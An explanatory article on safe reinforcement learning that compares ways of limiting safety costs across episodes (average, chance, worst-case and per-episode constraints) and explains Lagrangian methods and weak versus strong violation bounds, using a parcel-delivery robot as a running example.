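# Averaging safety violations across runs: what average, per-episode and worst-case limits promise

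## Episodes, costs and limits: ten runs scored six ways

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Engineers use it to control robots and to shape chatbots' replies. Reward alone does not keep such a system safe, since a robot may earn more by taking shortcuts too close to people or fragile objects. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, called a cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and sets a limit on it. The problem is usually modelled as a constrained Markov decision process, in which a system moves step by step through a series of situations, partly by its own choices and partly by chance, and must keep its costs within limits while it collects reward.

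A system's behaviour usually varies from run to run, so someone has to decide how the limit applies across runs. It can apply to the average across runs, the total, each run separately, or the worst run. The same behaviour can meet the limit in one of these senses and exceed it in another.

### The vocabulary, on one robot

A robot that carries parcels along city pavements chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives, for each situation, a probability for every possible action, so the same robot at the same corner may brake one day and swerve the next. An *episode* is one complete run, here one delivery. For a chatbot, an episode is one prompt and its response.

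The *cost* of an episode measures how much harm or rule-breaking occurred in it. Suppose the cost rises by one point for every second the robot spends too close to a pedestrian. The *limit* is the largest cost allowed, say 25. A delivery with a cost above 25 is a *breach*. If the cost is below the limit, the difference is the delivery's *slack*, so a delivery with a cost of 10 has a slack of 15.

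Researchers count in much the same way. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost at each step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a vase, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the tasks, and 25 remains a common limit.

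A point of cost can stand for different things. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for collisions, speeding, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted region. Some of these are all-or-nothing at each step, while others grow with the severity of the violation. A cost of 10 may therefore mean ten slight contacts or one deep intrusion, and no method of combining episodes can recover that difference.

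### Ten deliveries

The robot makes ten deliveries. Nine cost 10 each and one costs 150: two and a half minutes of crowding somebody on the pavement.

| Aggregate | Arithmetic | Result | Verdict with a limit of 25 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (9 × 10 + 150) / 10 | 24 | Pass | How much harm does a delivery do on average? |
| Sum of signed excesses | 9 × (10 − 25) + (150 − 25) | −10 | Pass | Have the ten deliveries together used more than their total allowance? |
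| Sum of breaches alone | 150 − 25 | 125 | Fail, if the allowance for breaches is zero | How much harm occurred above the limit, with no credit for good deliveries? |
| Share of breaches | 1 / 10 | 10% | Depends on the share allowed | How often does a delivery go over? |
| Mean of the worst fifth | (150 + 10) / 2 | 80 | Fail | How bad are the bad deliveries? |
| Maximum | 150 | 150 | Fail | How bad was the worst delivery? |

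Comparing the mean with the limit gives the same result as comparing the sum of signed excesses with zero, because the sum equals the number of episodes times the mean minus the limit, here 10 × (24 − 25) = −10. The sum makes it easier to see why the robot passes. The nine good deliveries are a total of 135 points under the limit and the bad one is 125 over, which leaves 10 points of slack. Letting slack in some episodes cancel breaches in others is *offsetting*, which various papers call error cancellation or safety compensation. The robot would still have passed if the bad delivery had a cost of 160, or even 250 if the other nine had zero cost.

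An *expected-cost constraint* applies the same test to the policy itself, averaging over all the episodes the policy could produce. If C is the cost of an episode and d the limit, the requirement is E[C] ≤ d. Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations, and they attribute its popularity to cost then having the same mathematical structure as reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example similar to the delivery example: a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean of 10, well below 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Safety Gym's numbers allow even worse episodes. A policy that behaves unsafely at all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty, and never otherwise, has a mean of exactly 25 and passes.

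Summing only the breaches sets every negative term to zero, so each episode contributes max(C − d, 0). Deliveries under the limit no longer offset breaches, but the total grows with the number of runs and is the same for one breach of 125 as for twenty-five breaches of 5.

The share of breaches has the opposite weakness of ignoring how large a breach is. It would still be 10% if the bad delivery had a cost of 26 or 1,000. A limit on the probability that an episode is a breach is called a *chance constraint*. To set one, the designer must choose the share of breaches to allow as well as the cost limit. The robot passes if the designer allows 10% but fails at 5%.

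The mean of the worst fifth is an instance of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs. This measure also requires a choice, in this case the fraction. For these ten deliveries, the worst tenth averages 150, the worst fifth 80, the worst half 38, and the whole set 24. Widening the fraction moves the measure from the maximum to the mean, so a CVaR reported without its fraction is close to meaningless.

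The maximum corresponds to an *almost-sure constraint*, which requires an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1. The correspondence is loose because the largest cost among ten deliveries can show that the requirement is violated but not that it is met, since an eleventh delivery could exceed the limit. These are only the main options. The survey sets out seven types of constraint, some of which apply at every step.

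Policies with similar mean costs can differ in how often they incur cost and how much they incur when they do. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports both the mean cost and the share of episodes with no cost. On a hard navigation task called Point Goal, its method had a mean cost of 18, and 68% of its episodes had no cost. An older method, TRPO-Lagrangian, had a mean cost of 17, and 79% of its episodes had no cost. Dividing each mean by the share of episodes with some cost gives the average cost of those episodes, which is about 56 for the new method and about 81 for the old one. Both methods would meet an average limit of 25, although the new one incurred cost more often and the old one incurred more cost in the episodes where it incurred any. The figures vary a good deal between training runs, so they do not settle which method is safer.

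### What the average runs over

The table combines ten deliveries by one robot. An average can also be taken over other things, and the safety guarantees in two papers may be based on averages over different things.

**Steps within an episode.** An episode's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, so a careful minute can offset a careless one within the same delivery. Designers often want this. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, for which a burst of high energy use is tolerable but a fully drained battery is not. A limit on every step would forbid the burst.

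A fixed policy produces both good and bad episodes because its choices are partly random and circumstances differ between episodes. Safety Gym, for instance, rearranges its obstacles at the start of each episode. An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over all this randomness.

**Successive policies during training.** A system's policy keeps changing during training, and researchers often add up the excess cost over the whole process. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) separates sums that allow "error cancellations" between training episodes (weak violation, in the terms used here) from sums that do not (strong violation). In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues do not consider sums that allow cancellation safe in practice. The measure that Ray and colleagues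 recommend for training is also an average, the total cost divided by the number of steps, and they concede that a training run with violent swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives the example of a robot learning to walk from one point to another. Its owner wants it undamaged on every walk, and a long-run total does not express that requirement.

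**Prompts or scenarios.** A chatbot's average cost is taken over the prompts in a test or training set as well as the possible replies to each. Very safe replies to some prompts can therefore offset harmful replies to others.

**Users.** A company may average costs over everyone who uses its system. If the robot's one bad delivery in ten is always on the same street, every delivery to people on that street has a cost of 150, while the average across all streets stays at 24.

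Preventing offsetting at one of these levels does not prevent it at the others. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the system runs during training has an expected cost within the limit. A safer policy earlier or later in training therefore cannot make up for one that exceeds the limit. But a single policy's low-cost runs can still offset its high-cost ones, and the paper states that its constraint does not guarantee a cost within the limit on every run.

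"Episode-wise safety" can mislead a newcomer. Kitamura and colleagues use it for a constraint on the expected total cost of each policy the system runs, one policy per episode. If the delivery robot's policy has an expected cost of 24, their definition counts it as safe in every episode, including the delivery with a cost of 150. A limit on each delivery's actual total would count that delivery as a violation, but calm seconds could still offset dangerous ones within a delivery. A limit on each user's average protects the people on the unlucky street as a group over time, but doesn't protect any of them on a given day.

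### Unused room and earned credit

Slack can come from two places, and the remedy for one does nothing about the other.

In most robot benchmarks, costs count contacts, seconds or distances, so they cannot be negative and the best possible episode has a cost of zero. Wachi and colleagues restrict the cost of a step to between 0 and 1 and note that its positivity is important for their theoretical analyses. Under this convention, slack is the unused room under the limit. A perfect delivery leaves 25 points unused, and no delivery can leave more.

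A limit of zero therefore rules out offsetting. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if every one of them is zero, apart from events of probability zero. Wagner and colleagues build on this fact. They accept positive limits for costs such as battery use or wear, where a little is tolerable if it stays rare, but reject them for collisions, where they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount. With a limit of zero and no allowance for breaches, all six tests in the table would give the same result. That result is usually a fail, since none of the methods Wagner and colleagues tested came near a perfect record on the harder tasks.

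*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models with a different convention for costs. It adapted the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's replies supply the training signal. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as harmful or harmless and also ranked pairs of replies by harmfulness. A second model, the cost model, was trained to give the more harmful reply of a pair the higher score, and to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. Zero is the score of an imaginary reply on the boundary. In training, the limit applies to the average cost over prompts and replies.

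A harmless reply now has a negative cost, so a limit of zero no longer prevents it from offsetting a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. One reply has a cost of −10 and the other has a cost of 5, which makes it unsafe, but the average of −2.5 is within the limit. The first reply could offset two replies as bad as the second.

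Signed costs cause trouble because they have no minimum, not because they can be negative. If we subtract 25 from every cost and from the limit in the delivery example, the robot has nine runs at −15, one at +125 and a limit of zero, and the verdict is the same as before. The robot's cost is lowest when no pedestrian is crowded and can't fall any further. The definition of a signed cost, however, allows a reply to score −20 or −40, and each further point below zero offsets more harm elsewhere.

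It is doubtful that those further points measure safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the pairwise ranking forces the cost model to rate one of two replies as less safe even when both are benign. It cites safe replies that the Safe RLHF cost model scored at 0.80 and 0.70, on the harmful side of zero, and links such errors to alarming keywords such as "lock picking". It instead uses a classifier that sorts replies into harmful and harmless. The objection applies more to the size of a score than to its sign, since Dai and colleagues also trained their model on the harmful and harmless labels, but the size of each score affects the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses signed costs, keeping the threshold at zero and counting replies above it as harmful.

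Researchers hold four main views on how to combine violations. Some limit the average. Others do not let good training episodes, or harmless replies to other prompts, offset bad ones. A third, stricter view limits violations in every episode or in the worst fraction of episodes. A fourth, now common in language model testing, scores a system by the worst result from repeated attempts to make it misbehave.

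## The case for limiting the average

Most work in safe reinforcement learning limits the average, largely because finding the best policy within that limit is hardly more difficult than finding the best policy without one. A more substantive reason to limit the average is that, for some harms, only the total matters.

### A problem that becomes linear

In a constrained Markov decision process, the task is to find the policy that maximises E[R], where R is the total reward of an episode, subject to the expected-cost constraint E[C] ≤ d. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

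Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The high street earns a reward of 10 and always has a cost of 40, while the back way earns 6 and always has a cost of 10. The limit on the average cost is 25. If the robot takes the high street with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p, so the limit allows p up to one half. The best policy therefore chooses between the routes with equal probability, earning 8 on average with a mean cost of exactly 25. Half of its deliveries exceed 25. These breaches result from maximising reward, because deliveries by the back way keep the average low enough for the robot to earn more by sometimes taking the high street.

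A real task has thousands of choices per episode, which makes for too many policies to compare one by one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* describes a change of variables that avoids this comparison for episodes of fixed length. For each step h, situation s and action a, let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in situation s at step h and takes action a. The expected reward is then the sum of q_h(s, a) × r_h(s, a) over all steps, situations and actions, where r_h(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that situation at that step. The expected cost is the same sum with the cost c in place of r. Both are linear in q, so if the robot cuts a certain corner twice as often, the expected reward and cost from cutting it both double.

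Some sets of frequencies are impossible, because the robot can only be at a corner at step 5 if it came from somewhere at step 4. For every situation s, the frequencies must therefore satisfy

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) × q_{h−1}(s′, a′),

where p(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in situation s′ leads to s. This condition is linear too. What remains is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. The policy can be read off the solution: in situation s, take action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b.

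The coin toss in the example is typical. Without a constraint, some optimal policy is always deterministic, and a computer can find it by working backwards from the last step. That method may fail once there is a constraint, because the best action at one corner can depend on how much cost the policy incurs in other episodes.

The frequencies show how often the robot crowds a pedestrian at step 300, but not whether it was also crowding someone at step 299 of the same delivery. That information is needed to apply a limit to each delivery's total, but not to the average.

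### A price on cost

The linear program requires known transition probabilities and has one unknown for every combination of step, situation and action. Even a task with 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 100 steps has a million unknowns. This approach is unworkable for a robot that steers by camera, so engineers instead subtract a penalty for safety violations from the reward.

The penalty for each unit of C is a number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier. The robot now maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with no separate constraint. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, so any existing algorithm will work. When λ is 0.1, the high street has a value of 10 − 4 = 6 and the back way 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot takes the high street. When λ is 0.2, the values are 2 and 4, and it takes the back way. The two routes are equally good when λ is 4/30, or about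 0.133.

A penalty may not be an exact substitute for the limit. For any penalty rate λ, the best value of the new objective is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, because a policy that stays within the limit gets a bonus of λ(d − E[C]), which is never negative. The lowest of these bounds may still lie above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. The example has no gap, because at a penalty rate of 4/30 the objective equals 8 for every mixture of routes, which is also the best reward within the limit. If the robot had to choose one route for good, it could earn only 6 within the limit while the bound stayed at 8.

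Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had shown that the linear program and its dual have no gap under appropriate conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same for continuous situations and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof examines how the best achievable reward changes as the limit tightens. For any weighted average of the visit frequencies of the best policies under a loose limit and a tight one, some policy produces those frequencies, and its reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the other two policies' rewards and costs. The curve of best reward against limit is therefore concave, which makes the lowest upper bound exact.

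A neural network cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They acknowledge that many networks in use do not meet the theorem's assumptions because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the zero duality gap to deterministic policies in continuous spaces. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can appear when the policy has to allow for uncertainty in the model of the environment.

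Nobody has to know the right price in advance. A Lagrangian method trains the policy for a while at the current price, measures the average cost, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. Starting from a price of zero with η = 0.001, the robot takes the high street and runs 15 points over the limit, so the price rises by 0.015 each round. After nine rounds it stands at 0.135 and the robot switches to the back way. Now the average is 15 points under the limit, the price drops to 0.12, and the robot switches back. In larger systems too the cost can swing around the limit, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports for most Safety Gym environments.

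The alternative is to choose a fixed penalty by hand and include it in the reward. In principle, both methods can reach the same trade-offs. But a designer can say what 25 seconds of crowding means, and wouldn't know until training was done that the matching penalty is 0.133 per second. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the boldest case for constrained learning, claiming that it is no more difficult than ordinary learning "save for the relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables", meaning the penalties. The swings in Safety Gym suggest that finding them is harder than the paper implies.

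### Costs that matter only in total

For some costs, the average is the right quantity to limit, not just a convenient one. Suppose the points measure tyre wear, and the robot's deliveries follow the pattern of the earlier table, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 42. Over 10,000 independent deliveries, total wear would average 240,000 points, with a standard deviation of 4,200, or less than 2% of the total. The operator who buys the tyres needs to limit that total, and limiting the mean does this. A cap of 25 on each delivery would rule out long trips to the edge of town even in a month when total wear was well below its limit.

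Fuel works the same way as long as the operator can refill between runs. So do many small harms to people. If the robot makes a passer-by step aside for a second, it hardly matters whether a hundred such seconds occur in one busy delivery or are spread across ten quiet ones. Using an average assumes that twice the points are twice as bad, whichever run they occur in. That is close to true here, unless all hundred seconds fall on the same pedestrian.

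Defenders can also point out that stricter limits may have no useful solution. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, consider a self-driving car in a city. Other drivers and pedestrians behave partly at random, so no policy can guarantee that the car avoids every collision. Methods that optimise for the worst case, in their view, generally produce policies too conservative for ordinary conditions, and a heavy enough penalty can produce a car that stays safe by never reaching its destination.

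### Averaging breaches instead of points

An average can also carry a promise about individual episodes if the designer chooses the cost for that purpose. Let B be 1 if an episode is a breach and 0 if it is not. The average of B over all episodes is the probability of a breach:

E[B] = 1 × P(C > d) + 0 × P(C ≤ d) = P(C > d).

A constraint E[B] ≤ δ is therefore both an expected-cost constraint and a chance constraint. A spotless delivery and one that stays a single point under the limit both score 0, so extra caution in one delivery can't offset a breach in another. The constraint limits only how often breaches may happen. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues test such a limit in a grid world with two bridges. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The agent learns to take the longer route.

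The standard theory assigns a cost to each step based on the current state and action, but a breach depends on everything that has happened so far. The designer can solve this by adding the history to the state. If the state includes the robot's running total of points, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the step where the total first passes 25 and 0 to every other step. For this reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on information about the path as well as the current state, and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) turns a constraint on whole trajectories into a constrained Markov decision process by enlarging the state.

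The construction is simpler when failure is an event and no running total is needed. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) plans for a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle. It counts 1 when the drone enters the failure state from any other state, and the expected total is the risk of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a similar equivalence, which relies on the marked unsafe state occurring at most once in an episode. For ageing structures, *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) checks total lifetime costs once, at the end of the planning period, to bound the chance that they exceed a threshold.

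One drawback of the 0/1 cost is that further crowding adds nothing to B once the robot has passed 25 points, so training a policy on B alone does not discourage crowding for the rest of that delivery. Adding a second constraint on the ordinary cost would discourage it to some extent, and the formalism allows this.

Learning is the larger difficulty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes the 0/1 signal as extremely sparse and shows that estimates based on it become unstable as the permitted share of breaches shrinks. If one episode in a hundred is a breach, a batch of a hundred episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, which leaves the training algorithm with nothing to learn from. The paper instead keeps the breach probability below δ by requiring the mean of the ordinary cost to be at least σ × √(1/δ − 1) below the limit, where σ is the cost's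 standard deviation. This gives a smoother signal but excludes some acceptable policies. With a standard deviation of 42 and δ at 10%, the delivery robot's mean would have to be 126 points below the limit. That is impossible with a limit of 25 and costs that cannot be negative, even though the robot's actual breach rate is exactly 10%.

### Rare severe costs and frequent mild ones

The main objection to expected cost is that it treats rare severe harm and frequent mild harm alike. Between episodes, low costs can offset high ones. Within an episode, a cost of 1 for each unsafe step ignores how severe the harm is. With one-second steps, a robot has a cost of 20 whether it brushes past twenty people for a second each or pins one person against a wall for twenty seconds.

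Ray and colleagues give the objection some support. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, but they open the same paper by calling certain errors unacceptable and saying that robots should never injure people while exploring. An average limit of 25 does not express that requirement, because it permits some violations.

One alternative measure is the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. The robot that brushes past people, with a safe moment between each, now scores 1, and the robot that pins someone scores 20. This measure also has a flaw, because a delivery with one ten-second scare scores the same as a delivery with six separate ones.

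A defender of expected cost can accept a limit on the average longest run of unsafe steps, because that average is itself an expected total cost. The robot keeps two counters, one for the current run of unsafe steps and one for the longest run so far in the episode. Each step that makes the current run the longest so far has a cost of 1. Since a run grows by one step at a time, these costs add up to the length of the longest run. The linear program and the Lagrange multiplier still apply once the counters are added to the state. Safe episodes can also still offset unsafe ones. For example, nine deliveries with no unsafe steps and one with a run of 150 average 15.

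A cost can also increase directly with the severity of a violation. In an experiment with a remote-controlled race car, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision that stops the car from four metres per second has the same cost as sixteen collisions that stop it from one metre per second. The designer has to judge before training begins whether the faster collision is sixteen times as harmful.

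The other reply is to lower d, and Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues work out by how much. They call a policy safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays within a set of safe states for the whole episode. Their training constraint is weaker because it limits only the average share of unsafe steps, but they prove that a policy is safe in this sense if that share is at most δ divided by the number of steps in the episode. This holds because every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of an unsafe episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps.

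In Safety Gym, where episodes have 1,000 steps, guaranteeing that 95% of episodes contain no unsafe step would mean lowering the limit from the usual 25 to 0.05, which is 500 times stricter. The two methods that Wagner and colleagues compared on Point Goal had mean costs of 17 and 18. The lower limit is also stricter than the guarantee requires. A policy that has ten unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.1 and fails to meet the limit, although 99% of its episodes contain no unsafe step. Lowering d is therefore a sound reply whenever some policy can meet the lower limit, and the theorem assumes that such a policy exists.

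Both replies work, but they make safety depend on how the designer sets the cost and limit rather than on the formalism. A designer who leaves the cost at one point per unsafe step and the limit at 25 gets no protection from either reply.

### What the definition is taken to promise

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* disclaims any guarantee for a single run. Its theorem guarantees that every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the learning process and the random models of the environment that the algorithm draws. If δ is 2.5%, one can be 95% confident that all these policies meet the limit in expectation, but this doesn't imply that 95% of runs stay within it.

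An expected cost can only be estimated, because measuring it exactly would take infinitely many runs. The paper averages the cost over a finite number of separate evaluation runs at each stage of training. For the race car, it reports the mean and standard error over three repetitions of the whole experiment. This is close to the usual practice of comparing methods on a benchmark by the average reward and average cost of their final policies. The error bars in a chart of these averages show how much the average differs between repetitions, so a method whose every run costs 24 and one whose runs alternate between 0 and 48 can produce nearly the same chart.

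## The case against offsetting between training episodes

Suppose the delivery robot learns on real pavements instead of in a simulator. Every training episode then takes it past real people, and a careful delivery on Tuesday does not help a pedestrian it crowded on Monday. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about a self-driving vehicle, which cannot compensate for crashing into a wall by driving overly safely in the next episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds the case of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe violations may cause irreversible harm. Researchers who hold this view apply the limit to the policy in each training episode and do not let a safer episode make up for a violation in another.

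### Weak and strong violation

Let J_k be the expected cost of the policy that the system runs in training episode k, d the limit, and K the number of episodes. Then

weak violation = Σ_k (J_k − d),

strong violation = Σ_k max(J_k − d, 0),

with k running from 1 to K. If there are several costs, each with its own limit, researchers usually compute the total for each one and report the largest. Strong violation is never smaller than weak violation, so an upper bound on the strong total also holds for the weak one. The reverse is false.

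The weak and strong totals can be far apart. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot alternates between the high street, at a cost of 40, and the back way, at a cost of 10. It is 15 points over the limit on one delivery and 15 under on the next. After 1,000 deliveries, its weak violation is zero, but its strong violation is 500 × 15 = 7,500, and half of its deliveries exceeded the limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) states more generally that if the excess alternates between +ε and −ε over K episodes, the signed sum never rises above ε, while the strong total reaches εK/2.

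The same offsetting can hide lost reward. Researchers measure that loss, called regret, against the best policy that meets the limit. Here, that policy chooses its route by coin toss and earns 8 per delivery on average. Each delivery by the high street earns 2 more than that and each delivery by the back way earns 2 less, so the alternating robot's signed regret is also zero, and it counts as a perfect learner under signed totals. Strong regret, which counts only the shortfalls, is 1,000.

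### The question that stayed open in 2020

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta describe the two kinds of total and analyse four algorithms for learning in an unknown environment.

Two of the four solve a linear program before every episode. Roughly, the program searches all models of the environment that fit the data so far and picks the best policy that meets the limit under an optimistic estimate of its cost. The policy can exceed the real limit by at most the amount that this estimate understates its cost, and that error shrinks as the robot revisits the same situations. This argument doesn't rely on slack in other episodes, so the bound applies to strong violation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, here and in all the bounds below, the bound grows in proportion to √K, so the average excess per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

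These guarantees take a lot of computation, and the algorithm must solve a new program for each episode. One of the two programs needs a separate unknown for every possible next situation, which turns the million unknowns of the earlier example into about a billion. The other avoids this but has a weaker guarantee when there are many situations.

The remaining two algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost, and need far less computation. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak totals for these algorithms. They believed the difference was real rather than the result of a loose proof, and traced it to the known convergence guarantees of the underlying optimisation methods. They left open whether better bounds were possible, which mattered because many practical algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning use multipliers.

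### Why the policy keeps swinging

A multiplier method controls weak violation almost by construction. Each round adds the step size η times the excess J_k − d to the price, with zero as a floor. Summing over the rounds gives

Σ_k (J_k − d) ≤ (final price − starting price) / η.

Weak violation therefore stays bounded as long as the Lagrange multiplier does, even if the multiplier never settles. With a step size of 0.001, the delivery robot's multiplier ends up alternating between 0.12 and 0.135, so weak violation never exceeds 0.135 / 0.001 = 135 points. Strong violation, however, grows by 15 points every second delivery, without limit.

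The swings occur because, even at the correct penalty weight of 4/30, the objective doesn't favour the even mixture that the limit requires, and the slightest change in the weight commits the robot to one route. Many algorithms adjust the policy more gradually, multiplying the probability of each action by exp(η × the action's value at the current penalty weight) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This makes the switch between routes less abrupt, but the policy and the penalty weight can still circle the solution without settling on it.

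The average of the policies does converge. Over many rounds, the robot takes each route half the time on average, which is the best policy within the limit, but on any given day it is committed to one route. These methods lack *last-iterate convergence*, the property that the latest policy itself approaches the best one.

### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues answered the open question for environments with finitely many situations and actions. They add two terms to the objective, which becomes

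E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) + τ × (H(π) + λ²/2).

We maximise this expression over the policy π and minimise it over the multiplier λ. The constant τ is a small positive number. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the expected sum over an episode of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Entropy is zero when every choice is certain and rises as the policy spreads probability more evenly across actions.

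The entropy term changes the policy update by adding −τ log π(a|s) to the reward at each step. An action that the policy takes 1% of the time gets a bonus of 4.6τ and an action it takes almost always gets next to nothing, which works against all-or-nothing switches. The other term changes the price update to

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_k − d),

kept between zero and a fixed ceiling. The price now loses a small fraction of its value every round, much as friction slows a pendulum.

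In the delivery example, suppose τ is 1 and the robot always uses the best policy for the new objective at the current multiplier λ. It then takes the high street with probability 1 / (1 + exp(30λ − 4)), which changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping as it did before. The probability is 60% when λ is 0.12 and 49% when λ is 0.135. With the same step size as before, λ settles at about 0.133 within forty rounds, and the robot keeps taking the high street 50.4% of the time.

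Its expected cost is then 25.13, slightly above the limit. The multiplier λ stops changing only if J − d equals τλ, so damping leaves a small permanent excess. A smaller τ reduces the excess but makes the curve steeper, which requires a smaller step size and more rounds.

The convergence proof follows a single quantity, Φ_k, which measures the distance between the current state of training and the solution of the damped problem. It combines the difference in action probabilities, weighted by how often the solution visits each situation, with half the squared difference in prices. Because the two added terms give the damped problem a unique solution, the distance satisfies

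Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)^k × Φ_1 + an error of order η/τ.

The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second stays small if the step size is much smaller than τ. Another inequality uses Φ_k to bound the excess cost of policy k itself, rather than the average over policies. If the algorithm can compute expected rewards and costs exactly, its latest policy is guaranteed to come within ε of both the limit and the best reward after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε^10, so halving ε multiplies that number by 1,024.

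In an unknown environment, the algorithm also has to estimate rewards, costs and transitions as it learns. Müller and colleagues prove that strong violation and strong regret both grow no faster than K^0.93 in this setting, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. This shows that a multiplier method can keep both sublinear, but the rate is very slow. Halving the guaranteed average excess per episode takes more than 15,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

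The experiment uses a random environment with five situations, five actions and five steps per episode. Cost conflicts with reward in this environment, because otherwise the limit is easy to meet and no swings arise. The undamped algorithm of Efroni and colleagues kept exceeding the limit throughout training, while the damped algorithm's swings died down. Changing the step size changed how fast the undamped algorithm swung but didn't reduce the size of the swings. The undamped algorithm still scored better on weak violation, which is the signed total, so anyone comparing the two on that measure would have chosen the algorithm that kept exceeding the limit.

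The experiment does not confirm the theorem's rate, because Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by hand. With the step size and τ that the theorem prescribes, the benefit takes many episodes to appear. They tried six configurations of each algorithm and reported the best.

### From a total to a number of episodes

A bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can go badly. Suppose the strong violation over K episodes is at most B√K, and let N be the number of episodes in which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at least ε. Each of these adds at least ε to the total, and no other episode subtracts anything, so

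N × ε ≤ B√K, and therefore N ≤ B√K / ε.

With B at 10 points and ε at 5, at most 200 of the first 10,000 episodes (2%) can have a policy that far over the limit. For a million episodes, the maximum is 2,000 (0.2%). The share shrinks towards zero even if the number keeps growing. The derivation fails for weak violation because episodes under the limit can subtract from the total violation. The alternating robot, for example, is 15 points over the limit in half its episodes, however long training continues.

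The bound only loosely limits how bad the worst of these episodes can be. Over 10,000 episodes it allows a total excess of 1,000 points, which could come from 200 policies that each exceed the limit by 5 points. In Safety Gym, almost all of it could also come from a single policy that behaves unsafely at all 1,000 steps and exceeds the usual limit by 975 points.

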